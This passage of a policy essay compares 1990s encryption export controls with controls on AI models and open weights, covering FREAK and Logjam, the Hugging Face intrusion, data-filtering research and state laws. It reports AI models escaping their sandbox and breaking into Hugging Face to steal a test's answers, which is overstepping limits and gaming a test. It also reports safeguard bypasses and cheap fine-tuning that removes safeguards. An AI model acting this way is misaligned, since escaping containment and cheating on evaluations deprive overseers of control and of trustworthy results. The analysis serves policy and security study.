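In both disputes the government acted before most of the evidence existed. The White House announced the Clipper chip in 1993, four years before Denning and Baugh's survey of criminals who used encryption. When the Bureau of Industry and Security cited chemical and biological weapons to justify its January 2025 rule on AI model weights, the two best-known trials had found no significant effect. NTIA had concluded six months earlier that models helped no more than the internet did.

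The 1990s claim that encryption would obstruct the police was better supported by public evidence than the biological claim behind the 2025 rule. Denning and Baugh cited more than 20 real incidents, though investigators usually got their evidence anyway. But no public example supported officials' gravest warning, that encryption would stop them from preventing a war or a mass killing.

The evidence about AI had improved by June 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. Attackers had used AI in real break-ins, so the claim that it helps hackers was at least as well supported as the FBI's complaint about encryption had been. The biological claim was still mostly about knowledge and planning, but it was backed by randomised trials, which nobody ran for encryption. Denning and Baugh could only collect cases from investigators who chose to reply, and could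 not tell how those investigations would have gone without encryption.

The biological claim also concerns the larger harm. It is that AI could enable more groups to kill on a huge scale, whereas the worry about encryption was that it would help existing plotters escape notice.

The history of encryption is a reason not to rely too heavily on early reassuring results. Encryption rarely affected wiretaps until companies built it into ordinary products, and then the share of wiretaps it affected rose steeply. AI's help in the laboratory could grow much faster, since a single new model can correct the mistakes that held people back in the last trial.

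## Who gains security from encryption and from open weights

A model that can help an attacker can usually also help the people trying to stop the attack. Supporters of open weights argue that wide access makes the public safer on balance, as cryptographers argued about encryption in the 1990s. The cryptographers were right, largely because encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. AI gives defenders no such built-in advantage, so the balance depends on how quickly they can act, and they can act much faster in software than in biology.

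### Why encryption favours defenders

A longer encryption key adds far more work for an attacker than for its user. The Advanced Encryption Standard, which replaced DES in 2001, scrambles each block of text in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key adds about 40 per cent more work for the user. An attacker trying every key has 2<sup>128</sup> times as many to try, a number with 39 digits. Faster computers barely change this, because ten extra bits would cancel out a thousandfold increase in the speed of every attacker's machines.

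Encryption also protects people who know nothing about it. A browser sets up an encrypted connection to a bank before the customer types her password. A thief can still steal a key or trick her into giving up the password, but giving encryption to everyone makes nobody's messages less secure. A criminal may use the same software to hide his own crimes without making her connection any easier to break.

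### FREAK and Logjam

The export controls removed some of this protection, and the damage continued for fifteen years after they ended. To sell web software abroad in the 1990s, American companies built in a weak "export-grade" mode. Among other limits, it capped keys at 512 bits for RSA, the public-key system that browsers used to agree on a secret key with a website. Keys of that length are weak because breaking RSA means splitting a large number into its two prime factors, and mathematicians know far quicker ways to do this than trying every possibility. Websites supported both the weak mode and the strong one so that foreign customers could connect. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak mode, but many operators never turned it off.

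In March 2015 researchers at Microsoft, the French institute INRIA and elsewhere announced an attack called FREAK, short for Factoring RSA Export Keys:

1. A browser asks a website for strong encryption. An attacker on the same network changes the request, so that it asks for the export-grade mode.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit key.
3. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key, though it never asked for one.
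4. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything that passes between them.

Factoring one key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many websites kept using the same weak key until someone restarted the server, so an attacker could factor it once and reuse the result many times. More than a third of websites with browser-trusted certificates, including the NSA's public site, still accepted export-grade encryption.

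Some of the same researchers announced Logjam that May, a similar attack on another way of agreeing on a key, which Diffie had helped to invent. Most of the work of breaking a connection depended on a single large prime number that thousands of websites shared. After about a week of preparation, the researchers could break each new connection in about a minute. Roughly 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

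There is no public evidence that criminals used either flaw before browser makers fixed them, and FREAK also needed a bug unrelated to the export rules. Still, a weakness the government had demanded for foreigners left Americans exposed long after officials dropped the demand.

### What open weights offer defenders

Supporters of open weights claim three main security benefits: outsiders can inspect a model, people can use it privately, and defenders don't need a supplier's permission.

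Of the security benefits of openness, inspection least resembles its counterpart in encryption. A closed model's developer decides who may test it and can keep the results private, whereas anyone can test an open-weight model, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI*. Some safety research also requires the weights. But while a cryptographer who reads an algorithm can often show exactly why it fails, someone who finds a fault in a model usually can't trace its cause, because developers rarely publish the training data. Outsiders also can't submit a fix for the next version, the way programmers do with open-source software.

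Private use of open weights is much closer to encryption. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to show anyone its patients' records, and no developer can alter the model or withdraw it. The foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have valued that protection against withdrawal.

The claim about permission got its best-known test a month later.

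### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. It uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how Hugging Face processed such files. It then stole credentials and used them to get into several internal systems.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried hosted models. This required submitting real attack commands, which the suppliers' filters blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

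The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen credentials left the company. According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), GLM-5.2 also helped them decipher most of the instructions that the agent had encrypted.

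Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with most of their usual refusals turned down and without the filters it puts on public products. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that was supposed to limit their internet access, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to the test.

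Coin Center had used this case to argue that safety rules bind defenders but not attackers. The refusals did hamper the investigators. But the attacker's developer had relaxed its safety rules for a test, so the intrusion is poor evidence of what criminals can do. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A ban on open weights would not have affected this attack, and it would have taken away the tool the investigators fell back on.

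Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. The advice is sensible, though Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in it because its business is open models.

Vetted access might solve much of the problem without open weights. OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller use of its models, and in October Anthropic merged its own schemes into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. A company that had joined such a programme beforehand might never have needed GLM-5.2. But it would still have had to send the attacker's data to a supplier, and small organisations may not think of applying until someone has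 broken in.

### When attackers download the same model

GLM-5.2 was as available to hackers as to Hugging Face. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argued that attackers could now run long hacking jobs without any supplier seeing them, while most defenders still couldn't use Mythos, the strongest hosted model. He was criticizing both the open release of GLM-5.2 and the limited access to Mythos. The second criticism would no longer apply if more defenders could use hosted models.

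Z.ai went further with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it trained specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai let selected security companies test the model for two weeks before releasing the weights.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried simple ways of getting around GLM-5.3's safeguards in simulated attacks. These worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. Better safeguards would not have helped for long, because users can remove them from a downloaded model. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the cost of doing so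 at under $200.

The predicted wave of attacks has been slow to appear. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert noted in October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because a hacker who runs a model on his own machine leaves no record with a supplier, and his victim could rarely tell which model he had used.

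### When disclosure helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. Critics of the decision borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. The critics thought that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the full model.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work for software because of its particular features. Publication helps attackers less if they would have found the information anyway, or if they lack the skill to apply it. It helps defenders only if an effective defence exists and they can get it to everyone at risk fairly cheaply. Software usually meets both conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes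 the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet.

In other fields, defenders can't make such easy use of published information. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, one building at a time. Publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge would help defenders even less, because it helps someone make a bomb but not protect against one.

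Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking mainly of faked voices and text, which exploit people's habits and so can't be patched like software. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. Since everyone can make that excuse, they argued, a researcher should ask what rule the whole field ought to follow. This is a good reply to a developer who points to Chinese competitors, but a weaker one to a government deciding on controls, because a government can't make foreign developers follow its rule.

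### Software flaws in 2026

AI has made security flaws much easier to find. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, and it credits AI with finding most of them (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). The count also rose partly because more organisations can now add entries to the public catalogue.

Attackers have not kept pace so far. The figures on exploitation below come from VulnCheck's Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*.

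| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 48,150 in 2025 | 100,222 by 13 November |
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of those published | 2.7% in the second half of 2023 | 1.4% in the first half |
| Exploited by the day of publication, as a share of exploited flaws | 29% in 2025 | 23% in the first half |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |

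VulnCheck counted 495 flaws that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. The number of published flaws grew by 45 per cent. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Garrity concludes that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers.

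The falling share of published flaws that are exploited is less reassuring than it looks, because the number of published flaws grows whenever more organisations start filing entries. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not calculate the share for this reason. Garrity also warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months late. His figures reveal almost nothing about the effect of powerful open-weight models, since Z.ai did not release GLM-5.2 until mid-June.

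Attackers are also getting faster. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw had fallen from 72 hours to 24. This average can't measure the same thing as an 80-day median, but both are falling.

Fixing software flaws is now slower than finding them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. Its public record listed 37,966 findings in early November, 217 of them marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous eight weeks Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

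VulnCheck's comparison is too harsh because, as Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the record omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. A later count in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) is more favorable, but developers had still patched only 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects by the end of November, or about one in eight. Many maintainers of this software are volunteers, and they also have to weed out false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner.

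Keeping a flaw secret until someone fixes it is also getting harder. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes an exception for software that nobody can update that fast, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

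Attackers may need much less than 30 days. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, which is free software, for patient records. More than 100 of its flaws became public in November. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of them on VulnCheck's decoy servers within a day of the flaws entering the catalogue. The decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks in 23 days. They can't show how many real clinics attackers got into, but a small clinic is unlikely to install a patch within a day.

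In the long run, AI may well favour defenders in software security, because a company can use it to search its own software for flaws before releasing it. The danger is greatest now, while the world still runs on software shipped without that search.

### Biology

Biology often meets neither of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. An effective defence may not exist. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine after four decades of work. Even when a defence does exist, it can't be distributed as quickly as a software patch. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December, and most of the world waited longer. Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time. A better model in every laboratory would have shortened the design stage, which was already the quickest, and an attacker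 doesn't need to run trials. Amodei's claim that open access favours attackers in biology therefore looks sound, provided that models do help people make pathogens.

Some defences, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, work against almost any virus. Governments can provide them without giving anyone an AI model containing the knowledge to build one.

Vetting is also less of a burden on defenders in biology. Vaccine developers mostly work for companies, universities and public laboratories that a model supplier can check, so the supplier could give most of them full access without releasing the weights. Software defenders are harder to vet because they include nearly everyone who runs a server. Filters also get in the way of biologists, but a vaccine researcher who is refused usually has time to apply for an exemption, whereas Hugging Face had less time because an intruder was in its systems.

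### How far the parallel holds

The parallel with encryption is closest when a defender runs a model on her own computers. She is then much like someone who holds her own encryption key, because no supplier can read her data or refuse her requests, and no government can order a supplier to cut her off.

The refusals that hampered Hugging Face also resemble the export-grade mode in that both were meant to restrict dangerous people but weakened others. But the export-grade mode gave attackers a way in, and it stayed on a huge number of servers for years after the rule had gone. A refusal only withholds help, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face fuller access within weeks.

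The parallel between encryption and open weights fails when attackers get the tool too. A bank customer loses nothing when a thief gets strong encryption, but she may lose a lot when he gets a model that finds flaws in her bank's software. She is safer only if the bank finds and fixes those flaws first. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones in hacking by several months, so a bank with access to the hosted models has that long to find flaws before attackers have an equally capable open model. Z.ai gave its security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, less than half the time Anthropic allows for fixing a single serious flaw.

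The case for open weights is plausible but unproven for hacking, and it would be stronger if developers gave defenders more time. It is weak for biology. A government might reasonably want to treat the two differently, but a model's weights come as one file that mixes what the model has learned about biological viruses with what it has learned about software.

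## Whether AI controls can be confined to catastrophic capabilities

In the 1990s the US government restricted nearly everyone who bought American software to hinder a small number of spies and criminals. AI controls could be much narrower, because hardly anyone needs the abilities that would let a person start a pandemic. But a government would have to find a rule that identifies those abilities, and most of the things it can easily measure are only loosely related to danger.

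### Key length

The encryption rules were based on key length, which is a good guide to a product's strength but not to who is using it or why. The 40-bit limit applied equally to a foreign scholar, a hospital and a drug dealer. Banks had an exception, but many of their foreign customers used browsers with export-grade encryption.

Encryption at the permitted strength soon became easy to break. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The next limit, 56 bits, was secure for little longer. In July 1998 the EFF found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build.

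Officials had no good place to set the limit on key length. If the NSA could easily break a key, a student could probably do so a few years later. Each time officials raised the limit, they came closer to permitting the encryption they were trying to stop.

### Training compute

The nearest AI equivalent is a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, so a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

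A developer knows how much compute it used to train a model before releasing it, and few developers come near the threshold, so universities and most startups would be exempt. That makes compute a more practical threshold than key length, but it is a poorer measure of a model's danger than key length was of encryption's strength. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points out that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and design as well as more compute. DeepSeek built competitive models despite American limits on chips.

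A compute threshold also misses small specialist models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) warn that biological models could help someone design new pathogens, although these models are much smaller than the leading chatbots. The largest model they trained took roughly 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations by the same rule of thumb, less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold. It would also have fallen below the separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

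Compute thresholds become too loose over time, because better algorithms make the AI models they permit more capable, and perhaps dangerous. Faster computers had the opposite effect on key-length limits, which became too strict as the encryption they permitted grew too weak to protect its users.

The January 2025 export rule partly addressed obsolescence. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their training exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This spared companies from controls that would have achieved little. But if a Chinese company had published a dangerous model, the rule would also have let American companies export the weights of slightly weaker closed models.

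### What California and New York call catastrophic

A law can also define the harm it is meant to prevent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes in a single incident: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model has to do this in one of three ways:

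- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. This is close to the idea of marginal risk, and it would rule out a model that only repeats a textbook.

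The threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests. An attack like Aum Shinrikyo's on the Tokyo subway would probably meet it on injuries alone. But the definition is surprisingly narrow for hacking. The second route would not cover a billion-dollar cyberattack if a person closely directed the model, because the model would be under human oversight.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's law in one respect. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments removed the ban and made the law similar to California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

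Both laws now mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither requires a licence before releasing a model. The laws are evidence that legislators can describe a catastrophe fairly precisely, but a ban would also need a way to tell beforehand which models might cause one.

### Tests before release

Capability tests come closer to measuring danger than compute does. A government could use compute to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide what to do next. Tests could also catch a dangerous small model, if someone thought to test it.

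Testers can miss some of a model's abilities, and a test of what the model knows can't separate good uses of that knowledge from bad ones. Even when a result is clear, people may disagree about how much it matters, as the dispute over Fable 5's safeguards showed.

Open-weight models need a harder test because an attacker can modify them. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that an attacker might recover abilities the developer had tried to keep out, either by fine-tuning the model (training it further on new material) or by extracting knowledge it still held. A tester who only asks the released model questions would miss this risk.

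The current federal review has two gaps. It excludes American open-weight models. Tech Policy Press argued against this exclusion in August 2026, on the ground that a company should reduce foreseeable risks whether or not it publishes the weights. The government also had not published the review's framework as of mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*. Without the framework, they also cannot check whether the threshold for review is narrow.

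### Removing dangerous biology from the training data

A model's weights come as one file, but the developer chooses its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving some biology out of the training data would make a model safer to publish.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used the unfiltered data. For the others, they flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen", and removed the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the total, from the main stage of training. In one version, a second program checked the flagged documents for the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

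The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. On a version of the test where they couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably harm their general abilities.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps.

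That is a big improvement, but it may not stop a determined attacker. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that such a fine-tuning run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had conceded that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They thought the main obstacle might be getting the right text, since their dataset and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to create. Truly dangerous material might be harder to collect, though nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

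An attacker might not need to retrain the model. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models could use it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes such passages helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. This weakness is serious if a model can search the web, but it matters less for information that is hard to find, because the attacker has to find it first.

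The results also don't measure all of the collateral damage. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of general ability because those subjects overlap too much with the material the filter targets. A vaccine researcher, unlike a lawyer or a chemist, therefore couldn't expect the filtered model to be about as useful as before.

More precise filtering might reduce this problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed ability in biology less than removing documents did. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about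 as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one-thirtieth of the computing.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and interrupted normal training with steps meant to make the model worse at medical text. Restoring the lost ability then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, undoing the safeguard would still cost only about $2,000, plus whatever it cost to find the text.

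Filtering has worked less well for specialist biological models. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences without any proteins from viruses. This made the models worse on viral proteins but not on others. Most of the loss was in the family of viruses that includes HIV, while predictions about mutations in the influenza family hardly got worse. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model. An attacker can easily find the data in this case, because the sequences are in public databases.

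All of these models are small. The *Deep Ignorance* models were trained with less than one four-thousandth of the computing in California's threshold. A far more capable model might infer some of the missing biology from the rest of its training data, although filtering has so far become more effective as models grow. The experiments are a good reason to filter training data before publishing weights, but they do not yet justify assuming that a filtered model is safe.

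### Filters on hosted models

Filters may be the narrowest control, because the developer of a hosted model can block particular requests or answers without removing the underlying knowledge from the model. The developer can also exempt vetted users and quickly change a filter that blocks too much.

AI controls work badly when they have to enforce a broad rule. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes what would happen if developers had to stop their models from giving foreigners any technical information covered by export law. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about weapons and other defence articles. Every model produced information that was probably export-controlled in at least one category, though the testers didn't build anything to check that the information was correct.

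An expert may need hours to decide whether a piece of information is controlled, and whether it can be shared also depends on who receives it. A company might be free to give it to a Canadian in Canada but need a licence to give it to a South African in the United States, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). It might be barred from giving the same information to a Russian in Russia. A filter can't reliably judge both the information and the recipient, especially when users lie about where they are.

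If developers blocked everything that might be subject to export controls, their models would become much less useful for aerospace, manufacturing and much ordinary research. Just Security therefore recommends strict rules for the most sensitive subjects and more flexible ones elsewhere. Filtering only for help with pandemic agents is easier, because developers can judge a request by its subject without knowing the user's nationality.

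Controls confined to catastrophic capabilities will still miss some dangerous uses and block some legitimate ones. Professional testers get past models' safeguards more than 70 per cent of the time, according to research that Just Security cites, and Anthropic's current biology filters stop many legitimate researchers. Export law may even hinder safety work. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk from them.

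### Releasing weights in stages

Developers cannot enforce filters once people run a model's weights on their own computers, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The obvious one is the developer's decision to publish the weights. After that, a government can still regulate companies that sell the chips or rent out the data centres needed to run or retrain the largest models. Such rules do little about small models, which run on ordinary hardware.

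A general licence requirement for open weights would be a blunt way to use the first chokepoint. Another article in Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access but do little about domestic misuse. It argues for judging each model separately.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes a system of tiers, in which a developer opens a model further only as evidence accumulates that the risks are manageable. The report notes that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models are about 400 times larger than others, so one rule for all of them would make little sense. It also found no common standard for these decisions, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

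The middle tiers are the hardest. If a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers, any one of them can leak the file. Meta shared its first Llama model this way in February 2023, and the weights were circulating publicly about a week later. Vetted access to a hosted model avoids this risk but gives researchers less freedom.

Some newer training methods might make tiered access more practical. Maiwald and colleagues describe attempts to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small group of weights, which the developer can delete before publishing the model. The developer could then keep the full version for trusted users. People might still be able to restore the deleted knowledge by fine-tuning, as they can with filtered models.

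Other proposals would put more pressure on developers to publish. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests protecting leading companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The blog post *Responsibility follows control* argues for blocking a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only if product safeguards and rules on use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time.

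The main disagreement is over the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* would require evidence that a model is safe enough to open, while the blog post would require evidence that it is too dangerous. For most models the blog post's rule seems better, because a mistaken release would do limited harm and blocking the models would sacrifice large benefits. For a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, conclusive evidence of danger may come only after the weights are out, which favours requiring evidence of safety first.

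### Biology and hacking

Biology is the best candidate for a narrow control. Few people need to know how to make a virus more transmissible, and developers can vet most of those who do. This knowledge also seems fairly easy to separate from the rest of what a model learns. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise scientific facts because only a small share of the documents contain them. Filtering has worked much less well against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

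Controls are hard to confine to catastrophic capabilities in virology because the early steps in making a weapon are also part of ordinary research. Restricting only the final steps would inconvenience almost nobody, but it might not stop someone who needed help with the earlier ones. Extending the rule to those earlier steps would affect thousands of legitimate scientists.

The ability to hack may not be separable from the ability to program. People who fix flaws in software and people who exploit them both have to find the flaws first. That takes a general understanding of software, which a model picks up from a huge amount of ordinary code. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about why filtering works, a developer probably couldn't remove a model's ability to find flaws without badly damaging its ability to program.

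A control on hacking therefore has to depend on something other than the capability. A developer can give defenders access first, check whether users own the systems they are testing, or block the later stages of an attack, such as stealing data. Most of these measures work only if the developer hosts the model. For an open-weight model, the main option left is to delay the release, which makes everyone wait, including people who have no interest in hacking.

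### Whether narrow rules stay narrow

Opponents of controls expect any narrow rule to be broadened over time. An official who allows a model that later helps a killer will face an inquiry, but one who blocks useful research usually won't, because nobody can identify the discoveries it would have produced. Officials therefore have an incentive to interpret "dangerous" broadly.

Recent events give this worry some support. The January 2025 export rule did not limit the use of hosted models from abroad, but the June 2026 order did, and it even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that if the Commerce Department now treats models as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers. If the department can also regulate remote access, its authority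 might extend to many activities that these export controls had never covered.

Supporters can reply that legislatures are able to write the limits into law. California's definition of catastrophic risk lists the kinds of harm that count, and officials can't add to the list. The state's technology department can recommend changes to the definition of a frontier model, but the legislature has to make them. Controls also don't always expand. New York weakened its law before it took effect, and the encryption limits loosened for most of the 1990s.

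But state definitions don't bind the Commerce Department. When it restricted Anthropic's models, a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority under the law. Congress would probably have to set any reliable federal limit. It could name the capabilities that justify a control, require published criteria, exempt capabilities already available elsewhere, and let companies appeal to a court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) also proposes building protections for speech into any licensing system.

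Limits of this kind would make a rule harder for officials to widen, but also harder to update. A compute threshold fixed by statute could become as outdated as the 40-bit limit, and Congress may be slow to replace it, as the failed encryption bills of the 1990s suggest. An expiry date would help, because the control would lapse unless Congress looked at the evidence again and voted to keep it.

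## What AI controls would cost in privacy, speech and dispersed power

Even a narrow AI control requires someone to decide who may use a model and to watch what they do with it. In the 1990s, opponents of encryption controls objected that the government would read private messages, censor scientists and gain too much power over everyone else. People now raise the same three objections to AI controls. The objection about power is stronger than it was for encryption, and the other two are mostly weaker.

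### Privacy

Weak encryption exposed private messages directly. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the best-known ruling against the export rules, the Ninth Circuit noted that email and mobile phone calls were easy to intercept, and that encryption might restore some of the privacy Americans had lost. The court suggested, without deciding, that the controls might affect the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches and the right to speak anonymously.

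A supplier may have to learn a lot about its users to enforce an AI control, even though the control doesn't unlock anyone's messages. To keep serving Americans under a lasting version of the June 2026 ban on foreign users, Anthropic would have had to ask everyone, including Americans, for proof of nationality.

Suppliers also keep records. Anthropic, for example, retains data from the use of Fable 5 for 30 days. Records help suppliers detect an attacker who divides a project into harmless-looking questions and spreads them over many sessions. But a month of ordinary conversations may include a patient's symptoms or the name of a journalist's source, which a thief could steal or a court could demand. Deleting the data after 30 days limits this exposure but also helps an attacker who works slowly, so a government worried about slow biological projects would probably want suppliers to keep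 records for longer.

A hosted model is in one respect less private than a Clipper phone would have been. Police needed a court order and two custodians to unlock a Clipper call, whereas the supplier of a hosted model normally receives every question in readable form. Most people accept this, as they do with email. A ban on open weights would mainly reduce the privacy of those who don't, because they could no longer run the model on their own computers, where no supplier sees their questions.

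Monitoring also produces many false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose a supplier has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning a mass killing. If its filter flags 99 per cent of the planners and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 99 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. That may be tolerable if the model only refuses to answer them, but much less so if the supplier reports every flagged user to the police.

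Supporters of controls can reply that monitoring a few models intrudes less than monitoring everyone. Nick Bostrom's remedy for a world in which mass killing is easy was close surveillance of the whole population, and governments would have less reason to attempt that if dangerous knowledge stayed rare. This is a good reply as long as the controls work, but if attackers can download an equivalent model from abroad, people may end up with both monitored models and mass surveillance. The reply also assumes that the rules exempt smaller open-weight models, so that people can still ask embarrassing medical questions in private.

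### Bernstein

Courts in the 1990s were fairly receptive to the speech objection. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in a paper, in two short computer programs and later in plain English instructions. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish any of the three abroad. It exempted the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

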